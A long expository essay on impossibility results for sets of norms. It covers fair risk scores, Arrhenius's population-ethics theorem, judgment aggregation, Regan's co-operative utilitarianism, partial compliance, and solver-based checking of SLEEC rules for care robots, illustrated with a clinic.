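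$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad\text{so}\quad (1-p)x = p(1-y).$$

If $y$ is less than 1, then $p/(1-p)$ equals $x/(1-y)$, which is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If $y$ is 1, then $x$ must be 0, and the software predicts everyone perfectly. These are the only exceptions for scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. With yes-or-no flags, the equation for $f$ gives another exception. If every flag is correct, the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, even if the software misses some non-payers.

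Using human judges instead of software wouldn't help, since the proof covers any way of assigning scores. Some researchers would drop calibration, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite work by Hardt and others that equalises both error rates without requiring anything like it. Defenders of calibration can answer that if a score means different things in different groups, officials have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Those who favour equal error rates can reply that an honest payer in group A has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of being flagged.

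The harm done by a mistaken flag depends on what happens to the person flagged, and Chouldechova's argument about unequal harm concerns flags that bring a penalty. If the clinic offered flagged patients help with their bills instead of demanding deposits, honest payers would have less reason to complain about a mistake, even though the error rates would be the same. The base rates may also be questionable. If "reoffending" means a new arrest, a group that the police watch more closely will have a higher recorded rate even if its members behave no worse.

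### How many people, and how well off?

Some norms affect who will be born, as a government's norms on family benefits or the climate may. Judging such norms by their results requires comparing populations of different sizes, which has proved unusually difficult.

Derek Parfit showed how steps that each seem harmless can lead to a disturbing conclusion. For example, a population might start with 1,000 people whose welfare is 100. Adding 1,000 people whose lives are just worth living, at 1, doesn't seem to make things worse if nobody loses anything. Leveling everyone at 51, half a point above the average, then seems better because it removes the inequality and raises the total. Both steps can be repeated, each time adding as many people as already exist. After seven rounds in all, there are 128,000 people with a welfare of about 2.8, and this outcome is apparently better than the original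 one. The Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for this kind of result, is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people with barely good lives is better.

A few philosophers simply accept it. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore built a theorem that doesn't assume they are wrong. He proves that no ranking of populations meets five conditions, which in rough form are:

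1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population.
2. Lifting enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as improving one other life slightly.
3. Lowering one of the best-off people slightly is acceptable if it lifts enough worse-off people to the same level.
4. There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
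5. Given any population, there are some excellent lives and some terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones.

His proof also chains small steps together, repeating the exchanges in conditions 2 and 3 to derive stronger conditions that permit large exchanges. These stronger conditions eventually contradict the remaining ones.

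Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, have to reject condition 5, because enough barely good lives will outweigh any amount of suffering. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if the amount is large enough. But their theory violates condition 4. With a critical level of 5, adding ten people at −100 changes the total by −1,050, while adding 300 people at 1 changes it by −1,200. The theory therefore implies that it is better to add ten people in agony than 300 people whose lives are worth living.

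Knutsson disputes the idea that good lives for some people can counterbalance suffering in others. Someone who agrees could reject condition 2, which sometimes lets gains to happy people outweigh relief for a person who is suffering. One could also question Arrhenius's assumption that a finite number of slight differences separates any two levels of welfare. Without that assumption, a theory can rank enough excellent lives above any number of barely good ones and still meet all the conditions. Arrhenius thinks the assumption is true, and it is hard to see where welfare would have to drop sharply during a gradual decline in someone's life.

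In *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, Arrhenius and Campbell see only three options: abandon a condition, become a moral sceptic, or explain away the theorems' significance. They find none of these easy. The proofs are also difficult, and in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas corrects an apparent problem in the theorem that Arrhenius favoured. The underlying conflict doesn't depend on that proof alone, since related arguments derive it from several different lists of conditions.

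### Norms adopted by vote

People who can't agree on a standard may prefer to vote on each norm. Suppose three partners own the clinic, and its staff can follow any two of these norms but not all three.

| | Same-day appointments | Twenty minutes per patient | No overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | For | For | Against |
| Partner 2 | For | Against | For |
| Partner 3 | Against | For | For |
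| Majority | For | For | For |

Each partner votes for norms that the staff could follow together, yet the partners adopt by majority a set that the staff can't follow together. This can happen only if the conflict involves three or more norms. Any two majorities share at least one partner, so if the partners adopted two norms that conflict with each other, at least one partner would have voted for both, which no partner does.

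The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of a court where a defendant is liable if and only if he had a duty not to do something and did it anyway. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that he had the duty, and a third accepts only that he did it. Two of the three judges therefore accept each point, but two also deny that he is liable, so the majority judgments are inconsistent with the rule for liability. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting.

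List and Pettit require a voting method to work for any consistent views, to reach a consistent verdict on every question, to count all voters equally, and to decide every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. In the court, "duty", "act" and "not liable" each have two votes, so the method must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them contradicts the law, and so does rejecting them, because that means accepting "no duty", "no act" and "liable". The same problem can arise with any larger odd number of judges, because the three propositions still have equal votes if we add pairs of judges in which one accepts both "duty" and "act" and the other rejects both. An even number of judges can split equally on whether there was a duty, which forces the court to accept both answers or neither.

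Each condition has its critics:

- List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, limits the views that the method has to handle. Majorities are consistent if the voters can stand in a line from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The clinic's partners can't line up this way.
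- A court or clinic can leave some questions open. If a norm needs more than two-thirds of the votes, three conflicting norms can't all pass, because some voter would have to support all three. The partners would then adopt none of them.
- The clinic can vote in order and skip any norm that conflicts with those already adopted. This always gives a consistent set, but whoever sets the order chooses which norm loses.

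Giving one partner all the power would also ensure consistency, though few people would call the result a vote.

Norms that don't conflict at all can cause a different problem. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described it in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). Here five people vote on three norms that they could easily follow together:

| | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Norm 3 | Votes lost |
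|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | For | Against | Against | 2 |
| Voter 2 | Against | For | Against | 2 |
| Voter 3 | Against | Against | For | 2 |
| Voter 4 | For | For | For | 0 |
| Voter 5 | For | For | For | 0 |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | |

Three of the five voters lose on two of the three norms. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) observes that in such cases a majority would vote for the opposite package, which here means having none of the norms.

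A final vote on the whole package doesn't settle the matter. If each person prefers whichever package matches their views on more norms, having no norms beats having all three by 3 to 2. But by the same margin, norm 1 alone beats having no norms, norms 1 and 2 beat norm 1 alone, and all three beat norms 1 and 2, so the voting could cycle forever.

The paradox can occur only when votes are fairly close. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) cites a rule that it can't occur if the average majority is at least three-quarters of the voters. This is because if more than half the voters lose on more than half the norms, more than a quarter of all votes are on the losing side, so the average majority is below three-quarters. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that the paradox also can't occur if every two voters disagree on less than about 41% of the norms.

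*The Price of Majority Support* also suggests looking among the packages that most voters support for the one closest to the separate majority results. In the table, if norm 3 is dropped, four of the five voters agree with the package on two of the three norms. Voters 3, 4 and 5 can complain that they won the vote on norm 3 but didn't get it.

How much this matters depends on what is at stake for the voter. If voter 1 cares about norm 1 far more than the other two, losing on those may not bother her. But if norms 2 and 3 put her in danger, even one 3–2 defeat is serious, and the number of defeats doesn't measure how serious. Consultation may reveal such differences, which a show of hands does not record.

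### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Concluding from any of these theorems that no norm set is acceptable requires a further premise, that an acceptable norm set must meet every condition on the list. The critics reject that premise, and the proof doesn't establish it. A theorem also doesn't apply where its assumptions fail. For example, if the clinic stopped asking anyone for deposits, it would have no wrong flags to distribute fairly.

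If Arrhenius's proof and background assumptions are right, at least one of his five conditions is false. Their probabilities of being false must therefore add up to at least 100%, so nobody can consistently be more than 80% confident in each of the five. With three incompatible conditions, the limit is two-thirds. A philosopher who thinks all five are close to certain has made a mistake, but the theorem doesn't show where. The clinic's owners have an easier problem with the deposit software, since they can choose which kind of error their patients should bear and tell them why.

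## If everyone follows the norms, does the group do well?

Suppose the clinic has removed the conflicts from its norms, its owners have decided which principles to give up, and the staff now do everything the norms require. It's natural to expect the outcome to be as good as the staff could have made it. The philosopher Fred Feldman used the name "principle of moral harmony" for the general claim that if all members of a group do what morality requires, the group does as well as it can.

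According to Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, consequentialists treated the idea that the group does well if everyone follows the norms as dogma until the second half of the twentieth century. His examples include Jeremy Bentham, Kurt Baier, Héctor-Neri Castañeda and J. L. Mackie. Bentham thought it almost a tautology that the more consistently his principle of utility "is pursued, the better it must ever be for humankind". Portmore (2015), in *Maximalism and Rational Control*, counts Castañeda among those for whom doing well collectively is a test that any moral theory must pass. Anyone who uses this test can reject a theory by finding one case in which everyone obeys it and the group could still have done better.

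Others might use the principle to support a theory. An act utilitarian could argue that only act utilitarianism guarantees the greatest benefit to the group, so we have reason to believe it. In *The principle of moral harmony*, first published in 1980, Feldman (1997) argues that such principles are false. He thinks the greatest mistake in this reasoning is assuming that a moral theory needs, or could have, this sort of justification.

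In one of Feldman's examples, which Portmore quotes, some adults take children ice skating and promise to do everything they can to protect them. The ice breaks under a child who is equally far from all the adults. They have no time to confer, and the ice will hold one rescuer but not two. Nobody goes. Feldman believes that each adult ought to have gone, but if they all had, they would all have fallen in.

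For an act utilitarian, each adult ought to have gone onto the ice because nobody else was going. If one adult had already been on the way, the others ought to have stayed back. So when all the adults rush onto the ice, each does what would have been right if the others had stayed where they were, but they aren't all doing right. The example refutes the claim that when everyone in a group fails to do what they ought, the group would have done well if they had all done it, but it doesn't refute the claim that a group does well whenever everyone in it does right.

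### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gave an example that does refute that claim for act utilitarianism. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and can't influence each other. These are the values of the possible results:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Act utilitarianism counts an act as right if no other act open to the person would have better consequences, given what others do. Suppose two people each choose whether to push, and the outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If both push, both act rightly, since either would have reduced the value to 0 by not pushing. But if neither pushes, both also act rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. So they can both do what the theory requires and still get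 6 instead of 10.

Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill, who know the facts and know this about each other, will act as if they had planned it together, and so will both push. Regan agrees that pushing is the sensible thing to do but denies that act utilitarianism implies it. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

It also doesn't help to argue that the two people are in the same position and so must have the same duty, which could only be to push. Regan changes the values to 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, so the best result requires two people in the same position to act differently. An agreement to push wouldn't solve the problem in the original case, because if both broke it, neither could have done better by keeping it alone.

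Another suggestion is to give each person an equal share of the credit for what the group achieves. Regan tests this on a group of 100 people. Any 60 of them can produce a shared benefit, and anyone who stays out does 1 unit of good elsewhere. Suppose the benefit is worth 110 units and 99 people are already taking part. The last person would get 110/100 = 1.1 units of credit for joining, so by this rule she should join, although her help adds nothing and she gives up the unit of good she could do elsewhere. Now suppose the benefit is worth 50 units and 59 people are taking part. A 60th person would get 50/60, or about 0.83 units, for joining, so by this rule she should stay out, although the group needs only one more person to produce the benefit.

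### Compatible with the best result, but no guarantee of it

The Whiff and Poof example shows that a group can fail to get the best result even if everyone satisfies act utilitarianism. However, Regan proves that everyone's satisfying it is always compatible with the best result. Suppose a group produces the best result it could, but one member, Smith, does not do what act utilitarianism requires. Smith could then have done something with better consequences, so the group could have produced a better result, which contradicts the assumption.

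In symbols, let $V(a)$ be the value of the result when the people in a group act according to pattern $a$. If $a$ is the best pattern, then

$$V(a) \ge V(b) \quad \text{for every pattern } b,$$

including every pattern that differs from $a$ in what just one person does. Act utilitarianism checks only those one-person changes. That's why it can approve a pattern that only a change by several people would improve.

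The distinction helps answer a familiar argument that act utilitarians would ruin every lawn. One person's short cut saves time and does little harm, so the theory seems to require everyone to take it. In Regan's version there are two walkers, Charlotte and Emily. The grass is worth 10, one crossing does 3 units of damage, two crossings destroy the grass, and each walker who crosses gains 4. The total is 10 if neither crosses, 11 if one does and 8 if both do, so each ought to cross only if the other doesn't. Both do what act utilitarianism requires only when exactly one of them crosses, which in this case is also the best outcome.

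If a thousand crossings together make a difference, at least one of them must make a difference when it is added to those before it, because the changes from each step add up to the total. So the objection that no single crossing ever makes a difference in a large group fails.

That still doesn't guarantee a good result. Baum discusses the gas shortage that Germany feared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when ministers asked households to turn down their heating. Critics said any one household's saving was too small to matter. If the total saving matters, one household's saving must be able to matter in some cases. But suppose a shortage occurs only when consumption passes a certain limit, and consumption is far above it. No single household can then prevent the shortage, even though all of them together could. As with Whiff and Poof, each household's choice may be the best available,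 given what the others do.

### Why rules about acts aren't enough

A different theory requires each person to do their part in the pattern of actions that would be best if everyone did their part. If Whiff and Poof both follow it, both push and get 10. But if Poof refuses, Whiff still has to push, and they get 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed. So this theory works when everyone follows it but can fail when only one person does. Act utilitarianism works for each person who follows it, even alone, but the group can still do badly when everyone follows it.

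Regan wanted a theory to be adaptable, meaning that the people who satisfy it, whoever and however many they are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. This is stronger than requiring the theory to succeed when only one person satisfies it and when everyone does, since a theory could pass both tests and still fail when two people out of three satisfy it.

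Regan then showed that a large class of theories can't be adaptable. He calls a theory exclusively act-oriented if, roughly, whether someone satisfies it depends only on which act they do from a list such as "push" and "don't push". It makes no difference how they decided or what they were trying to do. In Whiff's case, this means that whatever Poof does, the theory approves at least one of Whiff's two acts, and Whiff satisfies the theory by doing an approved act. The proof goes as follows:

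1. Suppose some theory $T$ is both adaptable and exclusively act-oriented, and suppose Poof doesn't push.
2. $T$ must approve at least one of Whiff's acts.
3. It can't approve pushing, because Whiff would then satisfy $T$ while producing 0 when he could have produced 6.
4. So $T$ approves not pushing, and Whiff satisfies $T$ by not pushing.
5. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies $T$ by not pushing.
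6. If neither pushes, both therefore satisfy $T$. They produce 6 when they could have produced 10, so $T$ isn't adaptable.

The proof covers act utilitarianism and the usual forms of rule utilitarianism, as well as theories nobody has thought of yet. A perfect method for finding the right act wouldn't help. If neither Whiff nor Poof was pushing, each could apply a perfect method for act utilitarianism and correctly conclude that they shouldn't push.

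Most norms in a clinic's handbook are about acts, so this limits what a handbook can guarantee. Suppose two departments have to choose between an old records system and a new one, with the values in Regan's table. The norm "Use whatever system the other department uses" permits both to keep the old system forever. The norm "Use the new system" gives 10 if both comply and 0 if only one does. Neither norm ensures that the departments that comply, whichever they are, produce the best result they can.

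But unlike a moral theory, a handbook doesn't have to work in every imaginable situation. If both departments reliably obey instructions, "Use the new system" is enough. A result of 6 may also be good enough for the clinic. Regan's proof refutes the claim that a set of norms always produces the best result, which is a stronger claim than most clinics would make.

### Co-operating with whoever co-operates

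Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, requires more than an act. Each person ought to co-operate, with whoever else is co-operating, in producing the best consequences possible given what the non-co-operators do. In outline, a person who follows it will:

1. be willing to take part in a joint effort;
2. identify the other people who are willing and who understand the situation;
3. find out how everyone else is behaving, or would behave;
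4. work out the best plan for the co-operators, given that behaviour;
5. do their own part in the plan.

If Whiff finds that Poof selfishly refuses to push, Whiff is the only co-operator, and his best plan is not to push, which gives 6. If both satisfy the theory, each recognises the other as a co-operator and both push. So, unlike with act utilitarianism, they can't both satisfy the theory and end up with 6.

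This requires them to know a good deal about each other. If Poof is willing but wrongly believes that Whiff is selfish, he won't push. Or he may know that Whiff is willing but think that Whiff mistakes him for a selfish person. There is no end to the possible mistakes, since each can also be wrong about what the other thinks he believes. Regan thinks it is enough if the co-operators share some basic true beliefs about the situation and each other, and have no false beliefs about one another's beliefs beyond those. Nobody has to hold infinitely many beliefs.

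Two people can also get the best result without co-operating. If both are selfish and push because they have misunderstood their own interests, the result is 10 by luck. An inspector who recorded only the result would count this as a success, but it gives little reason to expect another.

Nobody could carry out the full procedure every day, and Regan doesn't expect anyone to. In practice, people should make a reasonable guess about who is willing, estimate what the rest will do, and do their part. In a large group, it's enough to estimate how many people of each kind are willing, without knowing who they are. Ordinary institutions can supply some of this knowledge. If the departments announce their choices at a meeting before the new system starts, each can find out whether the other is willing.

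Even this theory isn't perfect. Regan imagines a mad telepath who will blow up Macy's, the New York department store, if Whiff uses the procedure. Whiff and Poof would then do better if Whiff didn't use it. Regan's definition of adaptability leaves out such direct effects of a decision procedure, and he accepts that every theory fails in some cases. An exclusively act-oriented theory fails in cases like Whiff and Poof's, while a theory that requires anything more than acts fails if someone punishes people for doing the extra thing. A more practical problem is that people need time to find out about each other. For a small decision, the time spent may outweigh the benefit of co-operating.

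### Duties to one's own children

Whiff and Poof both aim to make the overall result as good as possible. Many norms give different people different aims. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both would do better if both cooperated. Portmore doesn't count this against egoism as a theory of what is rational for an individual, because such a theory needn't work well for groups. A morality with the same effect is harder to excuse.

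Derek Parfit applied the problem to parents, who have special duties to their own children. Suppose two parents each have a sick child and one dose of medicine. Each parent's dose would spare their own child three days of pain or the other parent's child five. The parents can't talk to each other.

| | Second parent treats own child | Second parent treats the other child |
|---|---|---|
| First parent treats own child | 3 days spared for each child | 8 for the first parent's child, 0 for the other |
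| First parent treats the other child | 0 for the first parent's child, 8 for the other | 5 days spared for each child |

Each parent spares their own child three more days of pain by keeping the dose, whatever the other parent does. If both follow the duty to put their own child first, each child is spared three days, rather than the five they would be spared if both parents ignored it. The duty is meant to protect the children, but both are worse off when both parents follow it.

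This is worse than the case of Whiff and Poof, who could both satisfy act utilitarianism and still get 10. The parents can't both keep the norm about their own children and get the better result for them. Regan proves that the parents' problem can't arise when everyone has the same aim and each person has an act that is best whatever the others do. Starting from any pattern of acts, we can switch people to their best acts one at a time. No switch makes the result worse, so the final result is at least as good as the first.

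One remedy is to drop the special duty and have parents treat all children alike. But most of us think a parent who felt no more concern for their own child than for a stranger's would be missing something, even if the medicine went where it did the most good. A smaller change would be to add a norm that parents exchange help when they have good reason to trust each other. That keeps the duty and prevents the loss in many cases, but not when parents have no way to make or keep such an agreement.

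### Is the theory at fault?

Kierland (2006), in *Cooperation, 'Ought Morally', and Principles of Moral Harmony*, defends the view that people ought to do the best they can, when "best" is suitably interpreted. He argues that cases in which everyone does their best and the group doesn't are no reason to give up this view, and that theories that add a requirement to be co-operative have their own problems. If he is right, Whiff may have done nothing wrong when neither pushes, because the fact that the group could have done better doesn't show that either member could have.

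That seems harder to accept in a case that Portmore adapts from David Estlund. A patient will die unless Dr Slice operates and Dr Patch stitches the wound. If only one of them came, her death would be worse. Neither cares whether she lives, and each knows this about the other. Both go golfing, and each would have done so whatever the other did. It's hard to say that either acted wrongly by golfing, since neither could have saved her alone, yet something has clearly gone morally wrong.

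Portmore says the fault lies in the doctors' attitudes. Each ought to have wanted the patient to live and intended to treat her if the other was willing to help. His argument depends on an account of what a person's options are. Some philosophers count an act as an option if the person would do it by having the right intentions at the right times. Portmore objects that, on this view, a five-year-old at a keyboard has the option of curing cancer, because he could intend each keystroke of an email that explains the cure. He says an option must instead be under the person's rational control, which is the control we have over our beliefs, desires and intentions when we respond to reasons. The boy lacks this control over whether he writes the email, but the doctors have it over whether they care about the patient, even though nobody can simply decide to care.

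Portmore also revises the principle of moral harmony. Demanding the best possible result would be too strict, because a telepath might destroy the planet if either doctor wanted the patient to live. Portmore thinks morality can't require people to respond badly to their reasons, even to prevent a disaster. So his revised principle requires only the best result compatible with everyone's responding well to their reasons. Similarly, he thinks each adult at the skating accident ought to set out for the child while intending to stop if anyone else is going.

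Portmore expects Kierland to object that "ought" implies "can", and nobody can form a desire at will. He replies that the relevant "can" is about rational control. This reply has some force, because the doctors' indifference seems open to blame. But good attitudes may not be enough. Suppose Slice and Patch both care about the patient, but each has heard from a usually reliable colleague that the other is away. Both may respond sensibly to what they have heard, and the patient still dies. On Regan's theory, this would be a failure to co-operate because their beliefs were false. A clinic would do better to require doctors to confirm their availability with each other than to require them to care, since it can check whether they confirmed.

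Baum tries to save a form of act consequentialism without requiring attitudes or co-operation. The conflict he addresses arises when people together produce less than the best result, though none of them could have improved it alone. According to the usual theory, each of them acts rightly. But if an adequate theory has to meet the demand for moral harmony, at least one of them must have acted wrongly, so the usual theory is inadequate.

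Baum thinks consequentialists got into this difficulty by using the wrong methods for decisions that involve several people. An act's consequences may not be settled when the person acts, because they often depend on choices that others have yet to make. His multi-agent consequentialism uses ideas from game theory to evaluate acts in such cases. He considers several rules for doing so, including ones based on an act's expected value and on its best or worst possible result.

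Whiff's choice depends on the rule he uses. If he compares the best possible results, pushing is better, 10 to 6. If he treats Poof's two acts as equally likely, pushing is still better, 5 to 3. If he compares the worst results, the two options tie at 0. Under either of the first two rules Whiff pushes, and if Poof doesn't, the result is 0. Baum concludes that an improved theory can secure harmony in a broad class of cases but not in all, and that the remaining failures don't refute consequentialism.

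### When some people don't comply

Assuming full compliance makes these questions simpler than they are in practice. Rawls called this assumption in his own theory "strict compliance" and left questions such as how to punish people to partial compliance theory. Regan admits that no theory will be obeyed by everyone all the time, but he still judges theories by what happens when people do what they require. He would use rules of thumb to deal with human error.

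A reader of *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes Regan's book, objected to judging a theory by people who merely happen to act as it recommends. The reader argued that someone choosing a theory to follow should look at people who work out what it recommends and then do it, because others will form expectations about them. The post's author replied that the interest of Regan's question was theoretical. The reader's point is a good one for people choosing norms, who need to know what will happen once staff have learned the norms and patients know about them.

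Hooker partly accounts for this by supposing that the overwhelming majority, but not everyone, accept a code. Michael Ridge objected to choosing a single acceptance rate and proposed averaging a code's value over every rate from 0% to 100%. The two methods can favour different codes.

Imagine many pairs of people in the position of Whiff and Poof. Each person independently accepts a code with probability $r$, and people who don't accept it never push. Ignore the cost of teaching. Under the code "Push", the average value for a pair is

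$$10r^2 + 6(1-r)^2,$$

because pairs in which only one person pushes get nothing. Under "Don't push", it is always 6. A third code, "Push only with someone who accepts this code", is close to Regan's theory. If people who accept it always recognise each other, its value is $6 + 4r^2$.

| Share who accept the code | "Push" | "Don't push" | "Push only with someone who accepts this code" |
|---|---|---|---|
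| 100% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 8.16 | 6 | 9.24 |
| 75% | 6 | 6 | 8.25 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average over all rates | 5.33 | 6 | 7.33 |

If only the first two codes are available, someone who assumes 90 percent acceptance will choose "Push", while someone who averages over all rates will choose "Don't push". But an average that includes 5 percent acceptance is of little use to a clinic with good reason to expect 95 percent of its staff to comply, and a code chosen for 90 percent may do harm in a clinic that expects 60 percent. Weighting each rate by how likely it is would make more sense, though the clinic would then need evidence about its own staff.

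The third code does best, but only if people can recognise each other. If everyone accepts it but each person independently fails to recognise their partner a quarter of the time, the average value falls to 6, the same as if they never pushed. With more mistakes than that, up to a point, they do worse than if they never pushed.

The table also shows how people can get stuck following a code that leaves them worse off. When half of them push, someone who pushes can expect 5, since her partner will push half the time, and someone who doesn't push can expect 3. She does best by following the code, and so does everyone else who follows it. Yet the average pair gets 4, when every pair would have got 6 if nobody had adopted the code, and no one can fix this for the group by stopping alone.

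Critics of rule-consequentialism complain that the ideal code may be harmful in a world where few people follow it. For example, a ban on all violence, even in self-defence, does no harm where nobody attacks anyone, but elsewhere it stops peaceful people from defending themselves. A rule-consequentialist can add exceptions for self-defence and for preventing disasters, and has a reason to add them if the code is chosen on the assumption that some people will reject it. But the exceptions have to suit the amount of disobedience that people actually face, and one written for a few thieves may be too weak in a civil war.

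Assuming full compliance also makes some useful norms look worthless. If nobody ever leaked a record, teaching staff to tell patients about leaks would be a waste of time. Fines and complaints procedures would be useless too. A clinic that chose its norms on this assumption would leave all of these out and have no plan for a leak.

Partial compliance also raises a question of fairness. Suppose ten doctors at a clinic share the weekend shifts and four stop turning up. Under Regan's theory, the other six should do whatever is best given that the four won't help, which may mean working their shifts as well. This protects the patients, but the six can reasonably complain that they have to do extra work because others did wrong. The clinic could limit how many extra shifts anyone has to take and hire a locum for the rest, if it can afford one. If it can't, it has to choose between overworking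 the six and closing on some weekends.

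## What can formal proof and automated checking establish?

A few people can check four norms for conflicts by talking through cases, as the clinic might with its threatening patient. They are less likely to succeed with thirty norms that have deadlines and exceptions. Software can search many more combinations, and researchers have applied three techniques to norms:

| Technique | What people supply | What the software does | What comes out |
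|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability checking | Rules in a formal language | Searches for a course of events that fits a description | An example, or a proof that there is none |
| Model checking | A model of the agents and a property they should have | Explores every way the model could behave | Confirmation, or a run in which the property fails |
| Machine-checked proof | Definitions, premises and a conclusion | Checks each step of the inference and fills in small ones | A verified proof, or a step that doesn't follow |

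### Rules that a solver can read

Engineers who design robots for homes and hospitals sometimes write norms as SLEEC rules, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, developed a way to check such rules with a solver. The rules are in a language close to English. One of them, for a robot that helps people dress, reads:

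> when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

Here "OpenCurtainRequest" is an event, and "underDressed" is a measure, a fact the robot can look up at any time. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the "unless" clauses are meant to support principles such as dignity, autonomy and privacy.

To define what the rules allow, Feng and colleagues use traces. A trace is a possible history, with the events and measures at each point in time. Let $L(R)$ be the set of traces that obey every rule in the set $R$. The method looks for five faults:

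- **Redundancy.** Removing rule $r$ allows nothing new: $L(R \setminus \{r\}) \subseteq L(R)$.
- **Vacuous conflict.** No trace in $L(R)$ ever brings rule $r$ into force. A rule that curtains stay closed for 40 minutes after any request would do this to the 30-minute rule.
- **Situational conflict.** In some history nobody has broken a rule yet, but once $r$ comes into force, every continuation breaks one.
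- **Over-restriction.** The rules prevent something the system is for. If $L(p)$ contains the traces that achieve purpose $p$, then $L(R) \cap L(p) = \varnothing$.
- **Insufficiency.** The rules allow something they should prevent. If $L(c)$ contains the traces in which harm $c$ happens, then $L(R) \cap L(c) \neq \varnothing$.

The solver checks for each of these, except situational conflict, by searching for a single trace. To test whether a rule is redundant, for example, it looks for a trace that obeys all the other rules and breaks this one. Suppose one other rule requires the robot to signal when it is asked to open the curtains, unless the user is underdressed, and a second requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. The search then finds no such trace, so the 30-minute rule is redundant. It would not be redundant if the 20-minute limit were 40 minutes.

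A situational conflict is harder to find, because every possible continuation of the situation has to break a rule. Feng and colleagues look for a required action that is banned throughout its time window. Their method doesn't cover what they call transitive conflicts, in which nothing blocks the required action directly, so finding no conflicts doesn't prove that none remain. The solver can also report a conflict that would never occur in a real home, because its only information about the world comes from the rules and definitions.

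### A fall and a fire

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are, in plain words:

1. When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
2. When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person doesn't assent, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

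Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the alarm sounds at minute $s$. The robot has to call between $s$ and $s + 2$, but can't call before minute 4 has passed. It has no permitted time to call if

$$s + 2 \le 4, \quad\text{that is, if } s \le 2.$$

Calinescu and colleagues say the conflict arises when the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. But under the deadlines in their printed rules, an alarm after two and a half minutes would leave the robot half a minute to call.

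Calinescu and colleagues' repair cuts the ban to one minute, so the robot can wait for it to end and still call in time. This seems to work only if the robot reports each fall once. If it reports the same fall at minutes 0 and 1, and the user refuses help both times, the two bans cover minutes 0 to 2. If a smoke alarm sounds at minute 0, the robot then can't call in time. An explicit exception for smoke alarms would be safer. They give the alarm priority over the ban when they describe how the robot would run, but their revised rule doesn't mention alarms.

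The rule about falls also had a worse fault. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule stopped the robot from getting help for the people who needed it most. The solver reports this as over-restriction, not as a conflict between rules, and only if somebody has stated that the robot should be able to summon help for an unresponsive person. The revised rule applies the ban only to people who respond, so the robot needs a way to find out whether someone does, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

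### What the solver found

Feng and colleagues tried their method on nine systems, including care robots, a drone that detects tree diseases and a system that directs patients through emergency triage. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules in total, with 15 to 39 for each system. Checking each set took less than a minute.

The results were 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction, 38 cases of insufficiency and no vacuous conflicts. These total 68 faults, but the paper's abstract reports 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 faults for what appear to be the same 233 rules.

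Using the rules alone, the solver could find only the 28 conflicts and redundancies. For the other 40 faults, people first had to write down what the system was for or what it should never do. They also had to decide which of the solver's reports were faults, and they dismissed six. They discussed, for example, whether it was bad to let patients disconnect their health sensors. A solver can show that the rules allow this, but deciding whether they should requires weighing patients' freedom against their safety.

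Of the changes the groups made to fix faults, 60 percent added rules and 10 percent removed one. Each new rule can interact with the old ones, so the groups would have to run the check again. Everyone who wrote the rules was also a co-author of the paper, though they worked separately from the people who built the tool. Nobody made an independent list of all the faults, so we don't know what share of them the solver caught.

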